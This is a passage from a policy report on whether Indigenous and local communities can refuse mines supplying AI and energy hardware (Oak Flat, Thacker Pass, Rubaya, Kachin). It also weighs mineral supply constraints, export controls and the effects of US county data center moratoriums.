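Owen and colleagues chose the minerals behind this figure for their use in batteries, wind turbines, solar panels and power grids, so it doesn't measure mining for AI. AI hardware also uses copper, lithium and rare earths, but the study counts a copper mine the same whether its metal ends up in a car or a data center. The study also doesn't record whether the people living near each project agreed to it. The finding is good evidence that questions of consent will come up often, but it can't show how often companies mine without consent or how much of that mining AI causes.

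### What a mining claim gives a company

On US federal land, the main obstacle to tribal consent is the General Mining Law of 1872. It lets a company explore land that the government hasn't closed to mining, stake a claim and, if it finds a valuable deposit, extract the minerals without paying a federal royalty. The Bureau of Land Management or the Forest Service must still approve the company's mine plan. The agency must study the environmental effects and consult tribes about historic places, and it can demand changes, but no stage of the process requires a tribe's consent. Both agencies have generally held that they can't refuse a valid claim outright if the plan meets environmental standards.

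Hansel, Samon Ros and Myskow (2026) report in *How the Rush to Mine the Metal of the Future* that companies have staked claims for more than 100 US lithium projects, and that tribes are among the people most affected.

A mining claim may give a company weaker rights than the agencies' practice suggests. In *Arizona Mining Reform Coalition v. United States Forest Service*, appeals judges Smith and Rawlinson (2026) disagreed about how to value land that a company had claimed at Oak Flat. Judge Rawlinson, dissenting in part, called such a claim "a tenuous form of property" and noted that the United States still owns the land. On that view, the government could give the land to someone else and compensate the company. The government therefore has more freedom to protect a sacred site than it usually admits, though using that freedom could be expensive.

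Opponents gained another argument in 2022, when a federal appeals court blocked the Rosemont copper mine in Arizona. The court held that the mining law doesn't entitle a company to bury federal land under waste rock unless that land also contains valuable minerals. Most large mines need space for a lot of waste, so the ruling could have come close to giving opponents a veto. In practice, judges have let agencies fix the problem afterwards.

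Congress and the executive branch have also tried to speed up permitting. The FAST-41 program, named after the 2015 law that created it, publishes a timetable for each project and cuts the deadline for suing from six years to two. The environmental standards stay the same. In April 2025, the Interior Department went further with emergency procedures for some energy and mineral projects. These aim to finish a full environmental impact statement in about 28 days and can give tribes seven days to comment on historic sites. A tribal council might struggle to visit a site and speak to its elders in that time, and hiring a hydrologist could be even harder.

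### Oak Flat

Oak Flat is a high area of oak groves and rock formations about 60 miles east of Phoenix. Apaches call it Chi'chil Biłdagoteel and hold ceremonies there, including one that marks a girl's passage into womanhood. The government had protected the area from mining since 1955, according to Agri-Pulse's *Forest Service completes land exchange for copper mine*. Almost two billion metric tons of ore, about 1.5% of it copper, lie beneath the area.

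Resolution Copper, owned by the mining companies Rio Tinto and BHP, plans to remove the ore from below and let the rock above it collapse. The Forest Service expects a crater nearly two miles wide. The Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups suing to stop the project, says the mine would also deplete the region's groundwater.

In 2014, Congress added a land exchange to the annual defense bill that would give Resolution Copper the site in return for more than 5,000 acres elsewhere. The Forest Service first had to consult tribes, appraise the land and publish an environmental impact statement, but it then had to hand over the site within 60 days. Officials consulted the San Carlos Apache Tribe over two decades, but after 2014 they could not have kept the land out of the exchange even if the tribe had persuaded them.

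Apache Stronghold, a nonprofit, argued that the exchange violated an 1852 treaty and the Apaches' religious freedom. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act forbids the federal government to "substantially burden" a person's religion without a compelling reason. According to a later order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled six to five in March 2024 that the exchange did not impose a substantial burden. Most people would think that destroying the only place where a ceremony can happen does impose one.

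The majority relied on *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988), in which the Supreme Court allowed a logging road through a sacred area of a California forest. Under *Lyng*, the government may dispose of its land as it likes, provided it doesn't coerce or punish believers, discriminate against them or deny them benefits that other citizens receive. The majority found that the exchange did none of these things to the Apaches, so it did not consider whether the government's reason for the exchange was good enough.

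When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025, Justice Gorsuch objected that the courts would hardly have treated a plan to demolish a historic cathedral so casually. His comparison shows the flaw in the rule, which gives the least protection to religions whose holy places the government has already acquired. A congregation usually owns its cathedral, so property law protects the building even if religious freedom law doesn't. The Apaches have no such protection because the United States took control of their land in the nineteenth century.

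Another group of plaintiffs, including the San Carlos Apache Tribe, lost in March 2026. They had argued that officials stopped consulting seriously after withdrawing an earlier environmental study in 2021. Judge Smith wrote that the consultation laws require a process and "do not mandate any particular substantive outcome". He acknowledged "grave harms to Native religious practice" but wrote that Congress had chosen to transfer the land. Rawlinson would have stopped the exchange because the appraiser valued part of the site as ground for supporting a mine, without treating the copper as part of the sale.

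The government transferred the title on the day of the ruling, according to Resolution Copper (2026). The transfer covered 2,422 acres, including 740 acres of the Oak Flat Historic District (Northey and King, *Feds complete swap of Apache holy site to copper miners*, 2026). A group of Apache women made a last attempt to stop the project (Bryan, Associated Press, 2026), but the Supreme Court rejected the emergency appeal on March 19 (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Denies Bid to Stop Copper Mine Land Transfer*, 2026).

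On September 29, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case. In *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity counts five dissenters, including Chief Judge Mary Murguia, who wrote that the court should have taken this "second opportunity to fix our tragic error". Rickert (2026), in *Eleven Ninth Circuit Judges Urge Supreme Court to Protect Oak Flat*, counts 11 judges who criticized the outcome and wanted the Supreme Court to step in.

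The lawsuit over the environmental study continues in the district court, but the transfer is complete, so a judge who sided with the plaintiffs would have to undo it. Rio Tinto has approved another $144 million for the project, according to Jamasmie (2026) in *Rio Tinto injects $144M into Resolution Copper after Arizona land battle win*.

The government's case for the mine is mostly economic and military. USDA (2026), the department that includes the Forest Service, projects about 1,450 jobs, $80–120 million a year in state and local taxes, and $200 million a year for the federal government. It lists defense, power grids and electric vehicles among the copper's uses but doesn't mention AI.

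Several nearby towns, including Superior, supported the Oak Flat land exchange in court, which puts local control in conflict with Indigenous consent. If host communities should decide, Superior has a strong claim to approve the mine, since its residents would get many of the jobs and much of the traffic. The San Carlos Apache reservation is farther away, so the tribe's claim depends on its history at Oak Flat. A rule based only on who lives nearest would ignore that history.

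### Thacker Pass

Thacker Pass, in northern Nevada, contains one of the largest known lithium deposits in the United States. Northern Paiute people call the pass Peehee Mu'huh and say that US cavalry massacred their ancestors there in 1865. The federal government owns the land, and the nearest reservation, Fort McDermitt, is roughly 40 miles away.

The Bureau of Land Management approved the mine in January 2021, less than a year after it formally began the environmental study. During the review it wrote to three tribes, and it took their lack of objection as a reason to continue. Much of this happened during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many tribal offices had closed. The Reno-Sparks Indian Colony, which wasn't one of the three, sued along with others. In 2023 a judge found that the bureau had made a reasonable decision about whom to consult, but that it hadn't properly checked the company's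 right to dump waste on part of the site. The judge let the approval stand while the bureau did so. An appeals court upheld the ruling that July, and a later suit by three tribes also failed.

Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union concluded in a 2025 report that the US government had violated the right to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). They argued that a few letters could not amount to consent and that silence during a pandemic was not evidence of agreement. Lithium Americas, the developer, points out that federal courts upheld the permits. The government had argued in court that it made a reasonable effort to identify and contact the right tribes.

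These replies don't really answer the criticism. The judges decided whether the bureau had met its duty to consult under US law, and that duty is much weaker than the standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC).

The strongest evidence of local support is an agreement that the Fort McDermitt Paiute and Shoshone Tribe signed with the developer in October 2022. It promised training, hiring opportunities and a community center with a preschool and a space for cultural activities. Some members opposed the mine anyway, and the other tribes with ties to the pass weren't part of the agreement. The tribe signed 21 months after federal approval, so it could negotiate over benefits but couldn't have stopped the project by refusing to sign.

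Construction began in 2023, and Lithium Americas has aimed to finish the first phase in late 2027. In 2025, the federal government took a 5% stake in the company and another 5% stake in its joint venture with General Motors. The government is now an investor in a mine it regulates, so it is unlikely to give the tribes a more sympathetic hearing.

### Hermosa

South32, an Australian company, is building the Hermosa mine in the Patagonia Mountains of southern Arizona, part of the traditional territory of the Tohono O'odham. In 2023, Hermosa became the first mine to enter the FAST-41 program. The Forest Service gave its final approval in July 2026.

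Environmental groups sued that September. They point out that regulators approved the mine despite finding it would harm several endangered or threatened species (Myskow, 2026, *Environmentalists Sue Federal Agencies Over Nation's First Fast-Tracked Critical Minerals Mine*). Jaguars and Mexican spotted owls have protected habitat in the area. In December 2025, Arizona regulators had separately begun investigating contaminated water from the site.

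The case will test whether a fast-tracked approval will hold up in court, but it can't establish a right to refuse the mine. If the groups win, the agencies will probably have to redo part of their analysis and could then approve the mine again. A federal agency generally may not approve a project that is likely to wipe out a protected species, but it may approve one that destroys a tribe's sacred site, as long as it consults the tribe first.

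Federal permission also mattered less than the timetable suggests. South32 owns the private land at the center of the project and was already working on two mine shafts there in February, five months before the approval, so a tribe that waited for the federal process to finish would have found the mine partly built.

### Mines that federal law has stopped

Opponents sometimes defeat mines on federal land or under federal permits. In November 2024, the Hualapai Tribe won a court order pausing exploratory drilling for lithium near Ha'Kamwe', a sacred hot spring in Arizona. The judge agreed that the government probably hadn't properly studied the drilling's effects on the spring.

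Alaska's Pebble project would mine copper and gold near the headwaters of Bristol Bay, which has some of the world's largest wild salmon runs. In 2010, six tribes asked the Environmental Protection Agency to use its power under the Clean Water Act to prohibit disposal of the mine's waste. The agency did so in 2023, and a federal judge has upheld the decision, according to Alaska Beacon's *Federal judge upholds EPA's extraordinary ban of Pebble Mine in Alaska* (2026). The tribes got the result they wanted, but the agency held the veto, and a future administration could try to withdraw it.

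Treaty rights can give tribes a stronger legal claim. The Shoshone-Bannock Tribes of Idaho kept certain rights on land that they gave up to the United States, and courts have blocked a federal land exchange there because of those rights. The exchange would let the company J.R. Simplot expand its storage of phosphate waste near Pocatello. The dispute is unrelated to AI, but like the Oak Flat exchange, it involves a military budget bill. The bill, which was before Congress in December 2026, would revive the exchange, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho's Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (2026). If it passes, the tribes will lose the land despite having won in court.

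### What the Iñupiat got from Red Dog

An Indigenous community can get much better terms when it owns the minerals. The Red Dog mine in northwestern Alaska, one of the world's largest zinc mines, is on land that belongs to NANA, a regional corporation owned by Iñupiat shareholders and created under the 1971 law that settled Alaska Native land claims. The mine has a weak link to AI hardware because it also supplies germanium, which is used in fiber-optic cable.

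Many shareholders were wary of a mine because their families depended on caribou and fish. NANA considered the idea for several years before signing an agreement with the company now called Teck in 1982. Teck paid a small royalty until it had recovered its investment. Since 2007, NANA has received a share of the mine's net proceeds that started at 25% and rises by five percentage points every five years, up to 50%. The share has been 40% since 2022. Shareholders get preference in hiring, and a committee that includes local hunters advises on matters such as stopping trucks during the caribou migration.

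The settlement law requires NANA to share most of its mineral income with other Native corporations, so royalties from Red Dog reach Alaska Natives who live hundreds of miles from the mine.

The agreement didn't satisfy everyone. Residents of Kivalina, a village downstream, sued over pollution in the river that supplies their drinking water and settled in 2008. Like opponents on the Quechan reservation, they faced the difficulty that a body legally representing them had already agreed to the mine. But NANA's bargaining position was very different from Fort McDermitt's because NANA could have refused. Teck needed NANA's signature to build the mine, while Lithium Americas already had a federal permit.

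### Rubaya

The hills around Rubaya, in eastern Congo's North Kivu province, have supported farmers and thousands of miners who dig coltan by hand. Before the current occupation, a company with a government license and a cooperative of miners fought for years over who could dig there. Congolese law gives the state ownership of the minerals, so the farmers never had a clear right to refuse either of them.

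M23, an armed group backed by Rwanda, has occupied the mines since April 2024. UN experts estimated in 2024 that the group earned about $800,000 a month from taxes on the trade. Amnesty International's investigation accuses M23 of abusing miners and taking the ore to Rwanda, according to allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026). Amnesty says this may amount to pillage, a war crime. Rwanda denies supporting M23 or profiting from smuggled minerals. The mines are also extremely dangerous, and a collapse in January 2026 killed more than 200 people.

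No agreement made under M23's control could count as free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). A digger who accepts M23's terms may only be choosing the least dangerous way to feed a family. The Congolese government could object on the residents' behalf, but it can't enforce its decisions in territory it doesn't hold.

Only the buyers can safely refuse. allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026) describes how Global Witness, which investigates the trade in natural resources, traced more than 2,000 tonnes of smuggled Rubaya coltan into electronics supply chains. The ore got through despite due diligence systems the industry had helped design, finance and run. Once a trader labels the ore as Rwandan, a factory in Asia can't easily tell where it came from. Amnesty has also pressed the European Union over how it traces such ore, according to *De Rubaya à Bruxelles, la filière opaque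 du coltan étiqueté « Rwanda »*, an article on a Congolese news site.

Global Witness warns in allAfrica's *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm* (2026) that rising demand from AI and data centers could worsen these abuses. That is plausible, since higher prices make the mines more valuable to whoever controls them. But M23 seized Rubaya as part of a much older war, and slower growth in AI wouldn't end it.

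Boycotts can also harm people in mining regions. After the United States passed its conflict minerals law in 2010, many buyers avoided the region. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, estimated that infant deaths more than doubled in villages near the affected mines, probably because families lost income and access to health care. Nobody had asked those families to consent to the armed groups or the boycott. Buyers who can separate out ore from mines that M23 doesn't control should keep buying it.

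### Kachin State

The hills of Kachin State, on Myanmar's border with China, supply much of the world's dysprosium and terbium, heavy rare earths that help magnets work at high temperatures. Workers drill holes into a hillside and pump in a chemical solution, which dissolves the metals and drains into pools below. Chinese buyers then take the concentrate across the border for refining. The mining can poison streams and weaken slopes until they collapse. *How war in Myanmar is driving a deadly rare earth mining boom* (Fishbein and Naw, 2026) describes a secretive industry that pollutes communities and endangers its workers.

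The Kachin Independence Organisation (KIO), whose army has fought Myanmar's military on and off since the 1960s, took the main mining area around Pang Wa from a pro-military militia in late 2024. The KIO collects taxes and runs courts and schools, but no foreign state recognizes it as a government. Rare earths are one of its best sources of money to pay for the war.

Villagers still look to the Kachin Independence Organization (KIO) for protection. Burma News International's *Residents oppose push to expand rare-earth mining near Chipwi Town* reports that people in Jeitlwal, about four miles from the town, are resisting a mine that Chinese business operators want to open. They fear for their environment and livelihoods and have asked the KIO to intervene. In 2023, the KIO dropped plans for a rare earth mine in another part of Kachin State after residents protested.

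The KIO has since issued 14 rules for Chinese mining companies around Pang Wa, covering environmental restoration and the treatment of workers, according to Burma News International's *KIO Imposes 14-Point Environmental and Labor Rules on Chinese Rare-Earth Miners*. The rules could reduce the damage if the KIO enforces them. But the KIO also collects the tax and decides whether a company has complied, so residents have nobody independent to complain to.

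Kachin villagers have more influence than people at Rubaya because the KIO depends on Kachin support and so has to care at least somewhat about what they think. This is an insecure form of consent that lasts only while the KIO holds the territory and can afford to turn down the money. Myanmar's military has launched an offensive in at least five Kachin townships, partly to recapture the rare earth areas, according to KIO statements in Burma News International's *Intensified attacks on Kachin State rare-earth sites amid junta's 100-day military initiative*.

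Ali (2026) argues in *How Myanmar's rare earth elements reshape China's supply chain* that the minerals give armed groups leverage over China, whose refineries need them. China also has leverage because it is almost the only buyer. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had threatened to stop buying the minerals unless the KIO's army stopped trying to capture the town of Bhamo. The people of Jeitlwal have no part in those negotiations, though the outcome may decide whether their village gets a mine.

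## Whether refusal at a mine could limit the supply of AI hardware

Most opponents of these mines want to protect a place and aren't trying to slow AI down. But if their refusals reduced the number of AI chips, supporters of fast construction would have a stronger reason to override them, and campaigners for a halt could also apply pressure at mines. A single refusal is unlikely to reduce the number of chips, because AI hardware uses small amounts of most metals and its buyers can afford far higher prices for them.

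### How much metal data centers need

The most useful estimates come from the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI, though the IEA warns that public data on the minerals in data centers are "often highly contradictory". The demand column compares what new data centers would need in 2030 with world demand in 2024.

| Material | Main uses in AI hardware | Data centers' share of demand | Leading producers | Substitutes |
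|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Power cables, switchgear, cooling pipes | Up to 2% | Chile for mining; China for smelting | Aluminum in many cables; optical fiber for data |
| Silicon | Processors and memory | Up to 2% | China | None practical for processors, but the raw material is abundant |
| Rare earths | Magnets in fans and hard drives | Over 3% | China, with over 90% of refining | Weaker magnets; solid-state drives |
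| Gallium | Efficient power converters, optical parts | Up to 11% | China, with 99% of primary output | Silicon in many power converters, at lower efficiency |
| Germanium | Fiber-optic cable | No IEA estimate | China | Few for high-performance fiber |
| Tantalum | Capacitors | No IEA estimate | Congo 52%, Rwanda 16%, Nigeria 16% | Aluminum, ceramic or niobium capacitors, which may cost more or perform worse |

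Servers seem to use very little of the world's tantalum. If each contains a third of a gram, the roughly 15 million servers shipped worldwide in a year would contain 5 metric tons, or 0.2% of what mines produce annually. AI servers probably contain more than a third of a gram each, and some of the gas turbines that power data centers have tantalum in their blades.

### Four conditions for a shortage

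Refusal at one mine would reduce chip output only if the mine supplied a large share of the material, manufacturers had no ready substitute, stocks ran out before another source could replace the mine, and AI hardware companies could not outbid other users for what was left.

Suppose data centers use 11% of the supply of a metal, and a mine that produces 15% of that supply closes. The remaining supply is still almost eight times what data centers need, so if AI companies pay enough, other buyers will face the shortage instead. If AI companies could always outbid everyone else, they would run short only after the world had lost 89% of its supply. For copper, the figure would be 98%.

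A sudden mine closure could delay production for months, because a factory may need a particular purity of material and other buyers may have long contracts for what the remaining mines produce. But many mining disputes concern mines that haven't opened yet, which gives buyers years to find another source.

### Copper

Copper does not meet most of these conditions. Many countries mine it, and data centers compete for it with power grids, buildings, cars and factories. In 2025, incidents disrupted two of the world's largest copper mines, Kamoa in Congo and Grasberg in Indonesia. World mine output still rose by about 1%, according to industry data reported by JM Financial Services (2026).

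The ore beneath Oak Flat contains just under 30 million metric tons of copper, about as much as the world uses in a year. A mine would take decades to extract it, so stopping the project would reduce the world's annual supply by a few percent at most.

Refusals at many mines could matter more than refusal at one. The IEA expects copper supply from existing and announced projects to fall 25% short of demand in 2035, and prices had already reached record highs by April 2026. Copper accounts for about 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, so if its price doubled, that equipment would cost roughly 10–15% more. A company building a $10 billion campus would probably pay the increase, but a utility replacing old lines or a family rewiring a house would find it harder to afford.

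### Gallium, tantalum and quartz

Gallium comes closer to meeting the conditions. The US consumed 19,000 kilograms in 2025, and users held 3,400 kilograms in stock, enough for about nine weeks, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey data sheet (Schnebele, 2026). Almost all the world's supply starts in China.

Refusing a mine would hardly affect the supply of gallium, because the bottleneck is at the refineries. Bauxite, the main ore of aluminum, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium, so the 900 metric tons that producers recovered in 2025 equal the amount in 18 million tons of bauxite. The world mines more than 400 million tons of bauxite a year, but most refineries don't recover the gallium. Outside China, Japan and Russia, idle plants could produce around 100 tons a year, about five times what the United States uses, if somebody paid to restart them.

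AI companies could easily afford higher gallium prices. US imports of gallium metal cost about $15 million in 2025, while the largest tech firms' capital spending exceeded $400 billion, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Even if AI companies ran short of gallium, the first effect would probably be less efficient power supplies, because AI processors are made mainly of silicon.

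Tantalum is the better test of how much one mine can affect supply, because Rubaya alone produces about 15% of the world's coltan. When a landslide stopped work there in March 2026, European prices for tantalite, the main tantalum ore, reached $200–210 a pound, Shivaprasad and Sinha reported in *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears*. That was 90% higher than at the start of the year and the highest in more than two decades. Strong demand had also pushed up the price, so the landslide doesn't explain all of the rise.

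At that price, a third of a gram of tantalum costs about 20 cents. An AI server can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, so its maker would barely notice if tantalum's price rose tenfold. Makers of cheaper electronics have more reason to switch to other capacitors, which would free up tantalum for servers. In *Tantalum*, another Geological Survey data sheet, Friedline (2026) considers the world's known resources adequate for projected needs, and most of them are in Australia, Brazil, Canada and China.

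The mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, may come closest to meeting all four conditions. They supply most of the very pure quartz used in the crucibles where manufacturers melt silicon for chips. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024, but they restarted within weeks, and manufacturers had enough stock to continue production. A permanent closure would be much harder for manufacturers to cope with, but nobody there is trying to force one, and the mines are a major local employer.

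### What China's export controls did

Since 2023 China has restricted exports of several of these materials, which is the closest thing to a test of cutting off supply. It paused two of the restrictions until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with the United States, then extended both pauses by two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the extension for the rare earth controls, and Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports the one for the critical minerals ban.

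| Date | Restriction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Exporters need licenses for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | No gallium, germanium or antimony for the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027, except for US military users |
| April 2025 | Exporters need licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 (announced) | Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

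The pauses could easily end. The trade truce also expires on January 10, and Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods the day after China announced the second extension.

The controls raised prices a lot, and much more outside China than inside it. Gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). By spring 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much.

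China banned direct sales of gallium to the United States for most of 2025, but US imports of gallium metal more than doubled from 2024, to about 25,000 kilograms. Japan and Russia, the only other primary producers, together made about 9,000 kilograms. Much of the rest must have come from China through other countries, from older stocks or from recycled scrap.

Germanium was harder to replace. US imports of germanium metal fell by 67% in 2025, according to TrueSource Metals' summary of US Geological Survey (USGS) data. The United States also buys germanium compounds, and USGS's *Germanium* (2026) lists Belgium as the country's largest supplier of germanium overall from 2021 to 2024.

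There is no sign that AI chip production fell. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, while the ban was in force, though this is indirect evidence because some of the chips in those centers were made earlier. Most AI chips also come from Taiwan, which the US ban didn't cover, though China's licensing rules did. According to Modern Power Systems, the IEA named gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and grid connections as the shortages slowing AI in 2026. The shortage of packaging and memory factories explains the lack of chips better than a shortage of minerals does.

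Car factories did worse, as the April 2025 controls on rare earths forced some automakers to cut production or stop temporarily. The main problem was getting export licenses, since offering a higher price doesn't help if an official won't issue one. Price mattered less because, as IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) calculates, tripling rare earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car.

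A ban aimed at one country leaves the metal on the world market, where traders can reroute it. A village that keeps a mine closed can't choose which buyers to cut off. It removes the mine's metal from the market altogether, so every buyer faces the same smaller supply, and the richest can still get what they need. The experiment is therefore reassuring about small losses of supply but can't rule out trouble from a very large one.

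War has come closer than any refusal at a mine to limiting the supply of AI hardware. The 2026 conflict in the Middle East disrupted helium production in Qatar, the world's largest exporter, and the IEA reports that this affected semiconductor manufacturing. Unlike helium, most metals can be stored for long periods without difficulty, and the IEA estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could stockpile 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year in total.

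### Tracing metal back to a mine

A buyer who wanted to avoid metal mined without consent would first have to find out where its metal came from. The company selling a server is usually several suppliers away from the mine. Traders combine ore from many small pits, and smelters melt it together. The USGS fact sheet *Shift in Global Tantalum Mine Production, 2000–2014* reports that many companies in the tantalum trade publish no statistics.

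Trade records can also obscure where tantalum was mined. From 2021 to 2024, the United States got 64% of its imported tantalum ore from Australia and only 9% from Congo. But it bought 47% of its tantalum metal and powder from China, where much of Congo's tantalum goes for processing. A capacitor maker could buy Congolese tantalum as Chinese powder, with no mention of Congo on the invoice.

The US conflict-mineral rules cover tantalum but not copper, gallium, lithium or rare earths. If a company's first inquiry shows that its covered minerals may have come from Congo or a neighboring country, it has to investigate further and usually file a report, which often lists the smelters its suppliers use.

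Auditors concentrate on smelters because there are relatively few of them. They can check whether a smelter knows its suppliers, whether its purchase records match the metal it sells, and whether a mine's reported sales exceed what it could produce. Laboratories can sometimes match ore to a deposit by its chemistry, but not after a smelter has mixed it with other ore.

An audit of paperwork can do little to catch ore that has been falsely labeled. In eastern Congo and Rwanda, the ITSCI scheme attaches tags to bags of ore near the mine. Oakland Institute's *US Imports of Smuggled Congolese Coltan* cites a 2022 investigation in which Global Witness said the scheme appeared to launder conflict minerals. A smelter could hold a valid tag for every bag and still be buying ore from Rubaya.

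### Whether buyers could require proof of consent

Beyond these checks, a buyer could make local consent a condition of its contracts. The Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance, which certifies individual mines, already requires new mines that affect Indigenous peoples to obtain those peoples' free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). The buyer would also need to check when the community agreed, since a community may sign an agreement only after the government has approved the mine, as happened at Thacker Pass. Useful proof would show who had the authority to agree, what they knew, and whether they could have stopped the project.

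This would work best for a large mine with one owner and a recognized community beside it. It would be much harder for gallium, because a refinery may process bauxite from several mines. A certificate from Rubaya would mean little while M23 controls the mines.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than verification. The IEA argues that manufacturers can usually absorb the extra cost of buying metal from more diverse sources, because minerals are a small part of the final price. The same reasoning applies to metal mined with consent. But AI companies acting alone would have little influence over copper mining. Data centers buy only 2% of copper, so if they bought only certified copper, mines without consent could still sell to everyone else. Joining with carmakers and electric utilities would make it harder for those mines to find customers.

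A refusal is therefore more likely to change where companies buy minerals, and on what terms, than to noticeably reduce the number of AI chips. China's controls have already pushed buyers and governments to seek other sources. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and rare earth refining has expanded in the United States and Malaysia. Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public money to critical minerals in 2025, over four times as much as in 2023.

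People near those new sites may be able to get better terms, because buyers want alternatives to China and are willing to pay for them. But governments that have put public money into these projects may be reluctant to let residents refuse.

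## When local refusal stops a data center

A data center can't open without local permits, so a town has far more direct power over a project than villagers near a mine have over the supply of chips. But most of the restrictions that US local governments adopted in 2026 didn't stop a specific data center. A typical moratorium covers only new applications, so the project that prompted it can often continue. Opponents succeed more often when officials reject the project's application or the developer gives up before they decide.

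### Who has restricted data centers, and when

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) examines when refusals work. Miklian merged four public sources into an inventory of 2,191 US data center projects, then matched the projects to 603 moratoriums and other restrictions that local governments in 445 counties had adopted since January 2017. Of those restrictions, 534 date from 2026 and 58 from 2025.

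The list of restrictions comes from an inventory by the legal researcher Michael Bommarito. In April 2026, *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) could still call it a survey of data center, renewable energy and battery storage moratoriums, because the inventory then held only 222 entries across all the industries it covered. In June 2026 alone, local governments adopted 173 data center moratoriums, up from eight in June 2025.

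Miklian's total is much higher than other published counts. Brookings counted at least 100 localities with moratoriums in July, and Axios still reported "more than 300" moratoriums at the end of October. Miklian also counts other kinds of restriction, and includes 55 that had expired or that governments had replaced or rescinded, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The rest probably comes from how thoroughly each group searched, since a township's ordinance may appear only in its board minutes. Bommarito's systematic search ran only from May to July 2026, and 234 of the 603 entries in the count still need someone to check them against their sources.

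Counties were most likely to adopt their first restriction in the month a project was announced or the five months after. During those six months, a county's chance of adopting one in any given month was 1.76 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, a large increase given that the average across all counties and months was about 0.1%. The increase then fell to less than half a percentage point.

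### Counties that acted before a project arrived

Miklian found no recorded project in 256 of the 445 counties with restrictions, or 58%. Another 147 had a project by the month of their first restriction, nine got one only later, and the order is unclear in the other 33. Restrictions were still much more common in counties with a recorded project, where about 27% had adopted one, compared with 10% of counties without a recorded project.

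Officials often act because of data center plans in neighboring communities. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes several cases. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centers for six months because developers had approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no proposal, but officials worried about the local water supply and imposed a moratorium through 2031. Greenwood reports that Boise, Idaho, had no applications for what its mayor calls "mega data centers" when the city council paused them a week after the November election.

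Acting early also makes legal sense. A developer that hasn't applied for anything has no vested right to defend in court, and a council can write its rules without a particular company's lawyers involved.

Some of the 256 counties may have had a project that Miklian couldn't see, because a council that has heard a developer's proposal in confidence might pause data centers before the public knows about the proposal.

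A restriction in a county with no data center project may still keep data centers out, because a developer can read the ordinance and look elsewhere. Nobody can count the projects that developers decided not to propose, so counts of canceled projects miss what could be the main effect of these restrictions.

### What happened to projects that faced an early restriction

Miklian's most useful comparison covers 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of them, a local government somewhere in the county adopted a restriction in the announcement month or the five months after. By October 2026, developers had started building 18 of these 110 (16%), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47%).

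Most of that gap reflects differences in the projects' age and size rather than the restrictions. Of the 110 projects, 86 were announced in 2026, which left their developers at most ten months to break ground, while many of the projects elsewhere were years older. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9. At the rate of comparable projects elsewhere, about 27 of the 110 would have started instead of 18.

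Even that smaller gap is uncertain. Its 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 16.8 points fewer construction starts to 2 points more. This suggests that early restrictions may have some effect, but it doesn't rule out that they have none.

Restrictions worked better where residents had not been recorded organizing against data centers before the vote, the opposite of what Miklian expected. The adjusted gap was 20.2 points where none of four databases recorded a protest or other opposition before the first restriction, compared with only 1.4 points where at least one did. The difference is statistically significant, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1 points. The table shows how many projects in each group would have started if they had started at the same rate as comparable projects, estimated by applying the adjusted gaps to the number of projects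 in each group.

| Projects facing an early restriction | Started | Expected starts | Canceled | Neither started nor canceled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 in counties with recorded opposition before it | 17 | About 18 | 14 | 40 |
| 39 in counties with no recorded opposition before it | 1 | About 9 | 10 | 28 |

The most likely explanation is that residents usually organize after a developer has filed an application, when a pause on new applications comes too late. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously approved a 180-day pause on applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but kept the existing rules for two projects already seeking permits. The pause therefore didn't help residents who wanted to stop those two projects, though it gave residents a say over future ones. Independence, Missouri, likewise exempted a project by the AI cloud company Nebius that it was already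 reviewing.

A council that acts before anyone has protested may restrict a project before the developer has filed the application that would exempt it. If so, restrictions were weaker where people organized because those projects tended to be further along, not because of the organizing.

A less encouraging possibility is that the second group of counties has poor records. Miklian associates these counties with weaker local media, which may have missed groundbreakings as well as protests. The result depends on about eight missing construction starts, so a few unrecorded ones would change it a lot. Most of the 39 projects are also still pending, and developers could yet build many of them. The cancellation rate for the 39 is 26%, not much higher than the 20% in counties with recorded opposition.

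### Gaps in the construction data

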